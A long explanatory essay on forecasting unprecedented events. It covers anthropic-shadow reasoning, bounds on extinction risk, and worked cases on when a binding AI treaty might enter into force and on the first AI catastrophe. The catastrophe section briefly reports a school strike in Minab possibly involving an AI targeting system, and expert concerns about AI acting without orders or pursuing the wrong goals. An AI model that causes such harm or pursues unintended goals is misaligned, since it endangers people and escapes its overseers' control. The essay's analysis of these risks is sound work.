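Surviving the first shot gives the player information about the gun, and so a reason to keep it for a second round. A player who plans to keep the same gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for one who plans to switch. By Bayes' rule, a player who survives the first shot should be 99.9% sure of having picked the safer gun.

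The same reasoning applies to planets. Suppose the chance of an eruption in each period is either 1/2 or 1/11, and each eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone. The inhabitants of a planet look back over eleven periods and find one eruption.

| | Chance of eruption 1/2 | Chance of eruption 1/11 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone survives all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Survivors find exactly one eruption | 39% | 9.9% |
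| Both | 0.054% | 3.9% |

The argument for the shadow uses only the second row, where the high rate fits the record almost four times as well as the low one. If the two rates were equally likely at the start, the inhabitants would become 80% sure of the high rate. But survival is about 280 times as probable at the low rate. The low rate therefore fits the record and survival together 72 times as well, and the probability of the high rate falls to 1.4%.

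The inhabitants would get the same answer by counting the eruptions and ignoring the danger of extinction. Their chance of surviving one eruption is 10% at either rate, so it cancels out when they compare the rates.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) shows that this cancellation holds in general and calls the mistake a form of base-rate neglect. A doctor makes the same mistake by interpreting a test result without considering how common the disease is. When no one can survive the event, the second row is 100% at every rate, because all survivors find no record of the event. Only the first row then provides evidence about the rate, and it equals (1 − p)^n, the usual likelihood of n trials without the event.

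An analogy with a fishing net makes the shadow seem plausible. A net with six-inch holes lets smaller fish through, so its catch cannot show whether a pond contains any. Thomas replies that this depends on why the holes are that size. If someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes are evidence that there are no small fish. Similarly, the existence of people depended on the rate of fatal eruptions, so it is evidence about that rate.

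Thomas also imagines Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Jill could have looked at Earth and found it dead, so she can clearly treat its survival as evidence of a low rate. Jack could not have found it dead, but he and Jill can share everything they know about Earth's history. Their knowledge then differs only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, which gives them no reason to estimate the rate differently.

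### Whether one's own existence counts as evidence

Both sides can accept the figures in the table, but they disagree about whether the inhabitants may use the first row. Using it means treating their own existence as something that might not have happened.

The statistician Jonas Moss defended the shadow in the comments on Crisford's post. Moss compared the inhabitants to someone outside the universe who sees only worlds where no fatal event has happened. That person should use only the second row, because the selection guarantees a surviving world, but nothing guaranteed that Earth's inhabitants would survive. Moss gave up the argument after considering the choice between keeping and switching guns, finding it incoherent to ignore the possibility of death when estimating the risk but not when choosing a gun. Moss was still uncomfortable with pretending that anyone could have observed their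 own nonexistence.

The shadow is easier to defend if there are many inhabited planets, because some will have survivors even at the high rate. Someone's survival somewhere is then no evidence against that rate. What survivors can learn from their own survival depends on how they reason about their place in the universe. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) describes two well-known rules. The self-indication assumption favors hypotheses that make your existence more likely. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of a group of observers called the reference class.

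The conclusion can depend heavily on the choice of rule. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) considers what observers can learn from their own existence about the chance of life on a planet. Under one rule, they learn as much as an outsider who examines one planet and finds life there, but under another they learn almost nothing if there are very many planets.

For the eruption example, suppose there are very many planets and each has the same population until it becomes extinct.

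| Rule | Which rate the record favors |
|---|---|
| Self-sampling among people living after exactly eleven periods | High, by 4 to 1 |
| Self-sampling among everyone who ever lives | Low, by 13 to 1 |
| Self-indication | Low, by 72 to 1 |

Only the first rule restores the shadow. Crisford objects that this rule's reference class is arbitrary and hard to define outside a simple example, since it must include aliens at "the same point" in their history. The second rule gives weaker odds than the third because of the doomsday argument. That argument holds that a long future is unlikely, since it would make people alive today unusually early. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of reference class does not affect the main conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question.

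The case for counting survival as evidence is therefore stronger, although some researchers still defend the anthropic shadow. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, estimates that in most plausible cases the shadow shortens Earth's future habitability by a factor of 10 to 100, which would still leave at least millions of years. Turchin is more concerned that a catastrophe may be long overdue, so a small human action could trigger it.

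### A limit from the date of Earth's formation

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, looked for a limit on the risk that would hold even if our own survival were no evidence of safety. For most cosmic disasters, they could use the survival of objects whose destruction would not have killed us. For example, the other planets in the solar system have not turned into black holes, and astronomers can see many stars more than 10 billion years old. This method doesn't work for vacuum decay, which would reach us at the same moment as any light that could reveal it.

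For that case they used the date of Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were common, few regions of space would last long enough to form planets so late, and most observers would live on older planets. Suppose that, without decay, two equally large groups of planets would form, one 5 billion years after the Big Bang and the other 9 billion years after. If decay struck each region once every billion years on average, the late group would be only exp(−4), or 1.8%, as large as the early one. If it struck once every 10 billion years, the late group would be 67% as large.

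Tegmark and Bostrom combined this effect with an estimate of when habitable planets formed, and calculated the chance that an observer's planet would have formed as late as Earth or later. That chance is below 5% if the average time to vacuum decay is less than 2.5 billion years, below 1% if it is less than 1.6 billion, and below 0.1% if it is less than 1.1 billion. They concluded that the rate of vacuum decay is at most about one per billion years.

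Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, replied that the method works only for catastrophes that would also have stopped the planet from forming. An asteroid cannot destroy a planet that has not formed, so we cannot infer the rate of asteroid impacts from Earth's late formation. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for finding loopholes in the first version, and they rely on the formation date only for vacuum decay.

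Kent also criticized Tegmark and Bostrom's limit on the risk from accelerators. They assumed that natural collisions would cause such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators, which puts the risk below one in a trillion per year. Kent pointed out that the most cautious assumptions support a factor of only ten, which raises the limit to one in 10 billion. He did not think even one in a trillion was clearly acceptable, since the disaster would also prevent all future generations from existing.

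If survival does count as evidence, the formation date is unnecessary. Thomas uses the roughly 13.7 billion years that our region of space has lasted since the Big Bang. Dividing this by 3.00, as in the Poisson bound, gives an average time to vacuum decay of at least about 4.5 billion years with 95% confidence. This is a stricter limit than the 2.5 billion years that Tegmark and Bostrom found.

### A limit from the age of humanity

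Gott used humanity's age to forecast how much longer it would last. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used it to put an upper bound on the yearly chance of extinction from all natural causes together, including unknown ones. They assumed a constant rate and calculated how high it would have to be for humanity's chance of surviving this long to fall to one in ten, and to one in a million.

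| Start date | Years survived | Yearly chance at which survival has a 1 in 10 probability | Yearly chance at which survival has a 1 in 1,000,000 probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossils of modern humans in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

A yearly chance of 1 in 87,000 amounts to about 0.1% over a century. Here too, the limits depend on the start date. Counting from the origin of *Homo* lowers them tenfold, but this requires assuming that earlier human species faced a risk at least as high as ours.

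Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested whether the shadow could make these limits too low, as it might if only a species that has survived for a long time can develop the science to study its past. They modelled this development in four ways: a single chance event, an event that becomes more likely over time, a series of chance steps, and a process of fixed length.

When science was assumed to arise through a single chance event, the correction was small however slowly science tended to develop. It raised the one-in-ten limit by a factor of about 1.6 and the one-in-a-million limit by a factor of 1.2. This is because, when the extinction rate is high, the few species that develop science must do so early, before they die out. If science took a million years on average but extinction came after about 1,000, those few would typically have a history of only about 1,000 years. A record of 200,000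 years would therefore still be strong evidence against such a high rate.

The correction becomes large only if science almost never develops early. In the extreme case where it always takes 200,000 years, every species that studies its past finds a record at least that long, so under this approach the record gives no information. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before similar behavior became widespread in Europe, which suggests the timing was not fixed.

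They also compared their limits with the fossil record of other species, which we could study whether or not those species died out. The highest estimate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or a chance of about 1 in 560,000 a year for each species. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years. Both figures are consistent with the limits based on the past 200,000 years.

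Thomas argues that no correction is necessary in any of the four models. The correction takes it as given that humans survived long enough to develop science, but that survival is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. Including this evidence in the calculation restores the original limits, even if science always takes 200,000 years to develop. The limits therefore hold unless the time needed to develop science was almost fixed and survival is not evidence of a low extinction rate.

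These limits apply only to hazards that have stayed the same or declined. They don't cover extinction in a nuclear war, because nearly all of the 200,000 years passed before anyone had nuclear weapons. Only the record since 1949 is relevant to that risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that if Kennedy was right to guess a one-in-three chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction, the risk of extinction in 1962 was more than four times their most cautious limit for natural causes.

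Some hazards are only partly natural, such as a new disease that can spread much further by air travel than it could on foot. For natural disease to carry a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of human extinction, modern conditions would need to have multiplied the risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 under the strictest limit in the table.

### Which events the problem concerns

Ćirković and colleagues limit the anthropic shadow to hazards that could have destroyed humans or their ancestors, that are still very uncertain, and whose frequency researchers estimate mostly from traces on Earth. Better evidence from elsewhere removes much of the problem. For example, astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by searching for them with telescopes, and the risk from exploding stars by observing other galaxies.

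The problem also hardly arises for catastrophes that leave most people alive, because the survivors would record them. Suppose a nuclear exchange has a 1% chance of happening in a given year and a 90% chance of leaving survivors. The formula for the shadow gives a factor of 1.11, so even someone who accepts the argument should raise the estimated rate by only about a tenth. With a 99.9% chance of leaving survivors, the increase would be about 0.1%. Both corrections are far smaller than the effect of choosing 1998 instead of 1949 as the start date.

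## Worked case: the first binding AI treaty

Governments publish the date of every treaty signature and ratification, so missing observers are not a problem for this kind of event. But whether the first binding AI treaty has already happened depends on how a forecaster defines it.

The main candidate is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe, an organization of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, announced it as the first international treaty on AI when its ministers adopted the text in May 2024. But a state agrees to be bound by a treaty only when it ratifies it, and the treaty takes effect only after enough states have ratified it.

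| What counts as the event | Date |
|---|---|
| Ministers adopt a text meant to be binding | May 17, 2024 |
| The first signatories sign it | September 5, 2024 |
| The first signatory ratifies it | May 15, 2026 |
| It enters into force | Not yet |
| A treaty limiting the development of advanced AI enters into force | Not yet |

The event has already happened under the first three definitions, so there is no record of zero occurrences to interpret. The fourth definition fits the word "binding" best, because nobody has to carry out a treaty's obligations until it is in force.

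### One ratification out of five

To enter into force, the treaty needs ratification by five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states (Council of Europe, 2024). The EU ratified it in May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Its ratification counts toward the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state.

Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 20 states and the EU as signatories on October 23, 2026. Only the EU had ratified. Fifteen of the 20 states belong to the Council of Europe, and none of them belongs to the EU. The latest change Overheid.nl had logged by mid-October was Albania's signature in June.

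Some websites give a different account. Werner (2024), in *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, said in an August 2025 update that the convention had enough ratifications and would enter into force on November 1, 2025. The update listed the United Kingdom, France, Norway and Moldova among the ratifying states. The Dutch database shows no ratification by any of them, and France had not even signed. A month after the update, Wahl (2025) wrote in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* that the convention still needed its five ratifications. A forecaster who relied on the update would have recorded an event that never took place, which is a reason to check even a simple record against an official source.

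### Applying the time-invariant rule

If no other signatory had ratified by December 5, 2026, the convention would by then have been open for signature for 2.25 years without entering into force. The time-invariant rule, which uses only the length of the event-free period, gives a chance of 1/(2.25 + 1), or 31%, that it enters into force within the next year. This estimate depends on the start date chosen.

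| Counting from | Years without entry into force | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2019, the year work on a treaty began | 6.9 | 13% |
| Start of 2022, the year a drafting committee took over | 4.9 | 17% |
| Adoption, May 17, 2024 | 2.6 | 28% |
| Opening for signature, September 5, 2024 | 2.25 | 31% |
| Earliest possible entry into force, January 1, 2025 | 1.9 | 34% |

The dates for the early work come from the Council of Europe. Its first committee studied whether a treaty was feasible, and a second then negotiated it. The convention could not enter into force before it opened for signature, so only the last two rows of the table use a defensible start date.

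### What the formula leaves out

A treaty's own rules can make entry into force impossible for a time. This convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait that begins with the fifth ratification. Even if four more signatories ratified in December 2026, the wait would end in March and the convention would enter into force on April 1, 2027, so the chance of an earlier date is zero. The time-invariant rule gives an earlier date a 12% chance because it treats those four months like any others.

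Forecasting the fifth ratification instead is an easy way to correct part of the error. For the convention to be in force by December 5, 2027, the fifth ratification has to come by August 31. That leaves about nine months, or 0.74 years, so the chance falls from 31% to 0.74/(2.25 + 0.74), or 25%.

This is still too high, because the formula treats the fifth ratification as a single event that could happen at any moment, when four separate ratifications are missing. We can count ratifications instead, since one has occurred in 2.25 years. Adding the rule's usual virtual success, and assuming that ratifications arrive independently at a constant rate, the chance of at least four more in the next t years is

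q^5 + 5q^4(1 − q), where q = t/(T + t).

With T = 2.25 and t = 0.74, q is about 0.25 and the chance is 1.5%. The assumption of a constant rate is questionable because governments may move together once a treaty looks likely to succeed. If ratifications came twice as fast from now on, the chance would be 8%, and at four times the rate it would be 28%. The time-invariant rule's 31% therefore implies that the pace will more than quadruple. The calculation also ignores the requirement for three member states, and including it could only lower the chance.

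### How long earlier conventions took

Other Council of Europe treaties offer a check. Their dates come from three Council sources: a summary for the cybercrime treaty, the *Chart of signatures and ratifications of Treaty 197* (2017) for the human trafficking treaty, and a treaty list for the three protocols, which amend or add to older conventions.

| Treaty | Opened for signature | Entered into force | Wait in years |
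|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol on preventing terrorism | October 2015 | July 2017 | 1.7 |
| Convention on Cybercrime | November 2001 | July 2004 | 2.6 |
| Convention against human trafficking | May 2005 | February 2008 | 2.7 |
| Protocol 16 to the human rights convention | October 2013 | August 2018 | 4.8 |
| Protocol to the landscape convention | August 2016 | July 2021 | 4.9 |

Four of the five treaties were not yet in force at the AI convention's present age, and two of those four (50%) entered into force within the following year. But the table includes only treaties that eventually entered into force, so it leaves out any that stalled. The AI convention is also behind the two that entered into force within that year. To match the trafficking convention's wait, it would need four more ratifications by the end of January 2027. The trafficking convention needed ten ratifications, twice as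 many as the AI convention, so a high threshold does not explain the AI convention's slow start. If the AI convention takes as long as the two slowest protocols, it will enter into force in the summer of 2029.

News from individual governments is more useful than any of these averages. The European Parliament approved the convention on March 11, 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026), and the EU ratified it nine weeks later. Anyone who noticed the vote had good reason to expect the EU to ratify soon.

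Britain, which signed on the first day, has given no similar sign. In February 2026 Lord Clement-Jones asked in the House of Lords when the country would ratify. The minister's reply, recorded in Hansard's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026), listed the forums in which Britain was active but gave no date. In June another minister was asked the same question and replied, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the convention is flexible and creates no new human rights obligations, but also gave no date.

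British governments must lay a treaty before Parliament and then ratify it, so there should be some warning of ratification, though that warning may not come for years. UK Parliament's *Council of Europe Convention on the Manipulation of Sports Competitions* (2026) shows that the government laid that treaty in June 2026, almost 12 years after its adoption.

The chance that the AI convention is in force by December 2027 is probably below 10%, because it has had one ratification in 27 months and Britain has given no public date for ratifying it. A few governments could quickly raise that chance by starting their approval procedures.

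### A treaty that limits the development of advanced AI

Many people who ask about a first AI treaty mean something stricter than the Framework Convention, which does not apply to national defense and covers research and development only where testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Even once in force, the convention would not limit the capability of the AI systems that companies or governments may build.

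Suppose the event is a treaty in force that limits the development of advanced AI and binds both the United States and China. Naming the parties matters, because a group of smaller states could agree on such limits without affecting the leading developers. No such treaty has ever been in force, but there is no obvious date from which to start counting the years without one. Counting from 1956, when AI research began as a field, gives 70 years without a treaty and a 7% chance of one by the end of 2031 under the time-invariant rule. Counting from the end of 2019, the year the Council of Europe began its work on AI, gives 42%.

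The next table shows what each of the five views implies for 2027 to 2031. It uses the 2019 date, which gives seven years without the event by the end of 2026.

| View | Method | Chance by the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit | 95% Poisson bound | At most 88% |
| Ignorance prior | Laplace's rule with yearly trials | 38% |
| Ignorance prior | Haldane's 1932 prior, half on "never" | 4% |
| Age of the process | Time-invariant rule | 42% |
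| Comparable cases | First-trial probability from 1/271 to 1/31 | 2% to 12% |
| No single number | Walley's model with s = 1 | 0 to 42% |

The upper limit rules out almost nothing because it is based on only seven years. Laplace's rule and the time-invariant rule give high figures because their priors were implausible from the start. Laplace's rule would have put the chance of such a treaty in 2020 alone at 50%, when hardly anyone expected one.

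The range for comparable cases depends on how often a forecaster thinks serious proposals to restrict an important technology succeed. With one virtual success, a forecaster who thinks half of them lead to a treaty in force within 30 years should start at about 1/31 a year, and one who thinks a tenth do should start at 1/271. These figures are illustrations because nobody has a good list of such proposals, but people can use history to argue about the success rate.

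Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, are a discouraging precedent for a binding AI treaty. Countries have been discussing limits on these weapons for over a decade. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that a week of negotiations in Geneva ended on November 21 with an agreement to work on a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules. Seven countries had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook. The forum decides by consensus, so one country can block a proposal that most others support. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the result.

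The Framework Convention's timetable is another reason for a low estimate. Its drafting committee began work in 2022, and the convention cannot enter into force before April 2027, more than five years later. If talks on limiting AI development began in January 2027 and went at the same pace, the resulting treaty would not enter into force by the end of 2031.

Frightened or determined governments can move much faster. The Council of Europe's founding statute took effect 90 days after it was signed in 1949, with seven ratifications (Council of Europe, 2013). A treaty between only two powers would need fewer. But the United States and China are not negotiating such limits, so a probability of a few percent by the end of 2031 is easier to defend than 40%.

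### Mandates, drafts and signatures

Another year without a treaty would change these forecasts only slightly. Under the time-invariant rule, the chance of a treaty within five years would fall from 42% to 38%. For someone who started at 1/31, it would stay at about 12%.

A negotiating mandate, meaning a formal decision by governments to start writing a binding text, would change them much more. Suppose a forecaster gives the treaty a 5% chance of being in force by the end of 2031. If it is going to be, the talks probably have to start soon, so the forecaster puts the chance of a mandate in 2027 at 60% in that case and at 5% otherwise. By Bayes' rule, a mandate in 2027 would raise the forecast to

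(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 39%.

If 2027 ended without a mandate, the forecast would fall to 2.2%. The absence of a mandate is therefore much stronger evidence than the absence of a treaty, which everyone expected. The exact figures depend on the two assumed chances, but a mandate would matter unless the ratio between them were close to one.

By this standard, the events of September 2026 were weaker evidence than the headlines suggested. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), a response from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict controls on AI, describes a week at the United Nations that month. Twenty-two countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common standards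 for testing models. None of this started treaty negotiations, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The treaty defined here needs the United States, so as long as his refusal remains American policy, it probably outweighs the declaration.

*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports on an American bill from the same week that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal department to police the industry. Passing it would not count as the event, but the United States would then have less to lose by accepting the same limit in a treaty and more reason to want other countries bound by it.

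Once governments have a mandate to negotiate, a published draft shows how far they have got. The Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023) separated provisions that negotiators had provisionally agreed from those that the chair was still proposing. Ministers adopted the final text ten months later. For a treaty limiting AI development, a forecaster would look for agreed wording on what the limit is and how inspectors would check it, since even a long draft could leave both blank.

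Signatures show which governments are willing to support the treaty in public, but they are a poor guide to when it will bind anyone. The Framework Convention had ten signatories on its first day, including the United States, but more than two years later only the EU had ratified it.

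## Worked case: the first AI catastrophe

No official body decides whether a disaster counts as an AI catastrophe, so a forecaster first has to define how much harm is enough and how large a role AI must have played in causing it. Under some reasonable definitions, the first AI catastrophe has already happened.

### How much harm, and how much of it from AI

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) sets a low threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher threshold of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as a global collapse of democracy.

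Both definitions include a $100 billion threshold, but the first also counts events that cause 50 deaths, while the second requires a million deaths if the financial threshold isn't met. Manifold's prediction market question *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* values each death at $10 million. At that rate, 50 deaths equal $500 million, which is well below $100 billion, so an event would usually meet the first definition through its death toll. A million deaths equal $10 trillion, so an event would usually meet the second definition through its financial losses.

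AI can be the sole cause of a disaster, one of several causes, or a tool. It is the sole cause if a system does something nobody ordered and nobody has a chance to stop it. It is a contributor if the disaster required both an AI error and a human one, and a tool if people use it to do harm they intend. A forecaster who counts all three will include many events that also belong to other categories. For example, the forecasting group Samotsvety would count an AI-designed biological weapon used in a world war under AI, biological weapons and war.

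### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, a missile hit a primary school in the city of Minab. Reported death tolls range from more than 100 children to about 180 people, so the strike passes the threshold of 50 deaths. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the Pentagon was choosing targets with the Maven Smart System, a program that combines data and suggests what to attack. Maven runs Anthropic's Claude and helped American forces strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to The Next Web (2026).

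Sources disagree on whether AI caused the deaths at the school. OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, attributes them to an AI targeting error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who blamed humans. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States at fault and suggested that outdated targeting data may have led to the strike. The building had once belonged to Iran's navy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he did not know what part Claude had played, but that a human makes the final decision. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings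 five months after the strike.

This evidence suggests that human error was the main cause, though Maven may have passed on the outdated data, which would make AI a contributor. If catastrophes in which AI was used as a tool of war count, the record probably already includes one, even without Minab. Reason's *AI is already killing people* (2026) describes a documentary in which Israeli intelligence officers say they used AI to track and kill Palestinians in Gaza, including civilians. The Israeli military denies the allegations.

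The calculations below use a narrower definition, under which an AI error must kill at least 50 people who would otherwise have lived, or do $100 billion in damage. No known event clearly meets it.

### Three start dates

AI research began as a field in 1956. In 2012, a neural network's win in an image-recognition contest set off the current boom, and in late 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT. The table applies the time-invariant rule with each of these dates as the start of the record, and covers the period from December 2026 to the end of 2050. The last column treats Minab as a first event and gives the chance of another under Sevilla and Erdil's formula for records with one occurrence.

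| Counting from | Years so far | Chance by the end of 2050, if the record is clean | Chance of another by then, if Minab counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 70 | 26% | 45% |
| 2012 | 14 | 63% | 86% |
| Late 2022 | 4 | 86% | 98% |

The 1956 date is the hardest to defend, because for decades hardly anyone gave AI programs control over anything that could kill 50 people. The 2022 date suits disasters that only general-purpose models could cause, but it means using a four-year record to forecast 24 years, which Sevilla and Erdil advise against. The 2012 date is therefore the most reasonable of the three, though a catastrophe didn't suddenly become possible that year.

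The rule also gives the same probability to disasters of very different sizes, which is a worse problem than the start date. AI has never clearly killed 50 people by mistake, and it has never killed a million people or a tenth of humanity. Counting from 2012, the rule therefore gives each of these a 63% chance by 2050. All three figures can be right only if every AI disaster that kills 50 people goes on to kill hundreds of millions.

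### Counting use instead of years

Years are a poor measure of exposure when use is growing fast. Waymo's cars, for example, covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, and their total had reached 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. More than four fifths of those miles came in the final 18 months of that period. At the average pace of those months, the fleet would cover all 271.3 million miles in about 1.8 years.

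Suppose that AI use as a whole has grown in the same way and now stops growing. The clean record is then worth 1.8 years at the present level of use, and the chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2050 is

24/(1.8 + 24) = 93%.

The start date no longer matters, because so little of the use happened in the early years. If use doubled once more and then stayed level, the chance would be 96%. If better safety made each future use a tenth as dangerous, the chance would be 57%.

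Miles driven are only a rough guide to the growth of chatbots or military software, but the result depends little on the exact figure and far more on the assumption that the risk per use stays constant. The 93% is also too high because the rule overestimates the risk when a record is short.

### What the 2026 panel expected

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). From May 19 to June 10, 2026, it asked this panel how likely it was that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%.

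The survey took place after the strike on Minab. Panelists who thought the strike met the definition would have answered close to 100%, unless they took the question to cover only later events. The medians therefore suggest that most panelists did not count the strike.

Assuming the event happens at all, the panel's experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these figures by the forecasts for 2050 gives approximate overall probabilities for 2031 and 2035.

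| By the end of | Experts | Superforecasters | Time-invariant rule from 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 16% | 18% | 26% |
| 2035 | 31% | 35% | 39% |
| 2050 | 62% | 70% | 63% |

The experts' figure for 2050 almost exactly matches the rule's, but this is no evidence that either is right. For 2031, the rule's figure is well above the experts'. The rule can also match any forecast if the start date is changed. Counting from about 2016 gives the superforecasters' 70%, and from about 1982 the public's 35%. The rule also gives 63% whatever the size of the catastrophe, while the experts gave far lower figures for larger ones.

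The median expert put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. By 2100, the figures rise to 2% and 10%. A catastrophe here means that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

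### How forecasters reason without a precedent

The panelists thought mainly about how a disaster might happen. For the smaller event, they most often expected AI errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. Transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower.

In their written reasons about the larger catastrophe, optimists and pessimists both thought that faster progress would raise the risk by leaving governments and society less time to adapt. Some thought a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity was more likely, while others expected smaller disasters to serve as warnings and lead to protective rules first. In that second case, the first AI catastrophe could lower the chance of a worse one, whereas an estimate from the time-invariant rule would rise after any occurrence.

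Panelists also disagreed about how much catastrophic risk to attribute to AI. Some attributed most of it to AI and argued that AI was becoming part of every route to disaster, so a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others gave AI a smaller share and saw the other dangers as large in their own right. Two people could expect the same wars and pandemics and still give very different probabilities of an AI catastrophe.

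An older forecast shows the arithmetic that such reasoning can involve. In October 2024, Samotsvety's members estimated the chance that AI would cause more than a million deaths in a single year within the next ten. One of them put the chance of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, at 40%. This forecaster thought a million deaths 70% likely if it arrived and 20% likely if it did not, which gives

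0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%.

Breaking the question into steps makes it easier to see where people disagree, but there were no past cases for any of the three inputs. Six members gave final answers from 1% to 40%, which the group combined into about 10%. Another commenter wavered between 0.2% and 20%.

Prediction markets have not resolved this uncertainty. In October 2025, Manifold's traders gave a 25% chance that AI decisions would directly cause $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths by the end of 2026, and a 71% chance by the end of 2030. On an easier Metaculus question, *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023), forecasters put the chance of a major attack that relied on large language models before 2025 below 1%, and no such attack took place. One correct forecast like this is weak evidence of skill, since anyone who gives 1% to every unprecedented event will look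 right almost every time.

### The Delphi study of 24 risks

Saeri and colleagues questioned 272 AI experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others' answers and reasons. Experts rated only risks they were familiar with, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030.

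The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic harm if organizations and governments carried on as usual. Assuming practical, cost-effective precautions, they still put five risks above 10% and none below 5%. The table gives the average answers for four of the most severe risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
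| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* introduced the results as a one-in-five chance of mass harm that "could kill millions". But a risk could reach the catastrophic level through financial losses alone, with no deaths. Saeri and colleagues also did not ask for the overall probability of a catastrophe, and they warn readers against assuming that it is high. If 18 risks each had exactly a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. If the risks overlapped completely, it could be as low as the study's largest figure for a single risk, 21.5%.

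These answers look hard to reconcile with those of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Its experts gave about a 16% chance by 2031 to an event with only 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, while the Delphi experts gave a single risk more than a 20% chance by 2030, even though their threshold for deaths was a million. Part of the explanation is that the Delphi definition includes intangible harm and seems to allow for losses that build up gradually. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks were already causing more than $10 billion in damage a year. Fraud could pass the new threshold over several years without any single event that people would call a catastrophe.

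The two groups also summarized their answers differently. The Delphi figures are averages, so a few very worried experts can raise them considerably. If nine people say 5% and one says 95%, the average is 14% but the median is 5%. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The experts disagreed most about risks with no historical rate to start from, such as AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

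### What incident records add

By September 2026, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, had numbered its entries up to 1,697. Most are far from catastrophic. The latest at the time involved a police officer who used a license-plate reader system to track a woman. The database helps show which kinds of failure are common, but its total is a poor measure of danger because it also rises when people report more.

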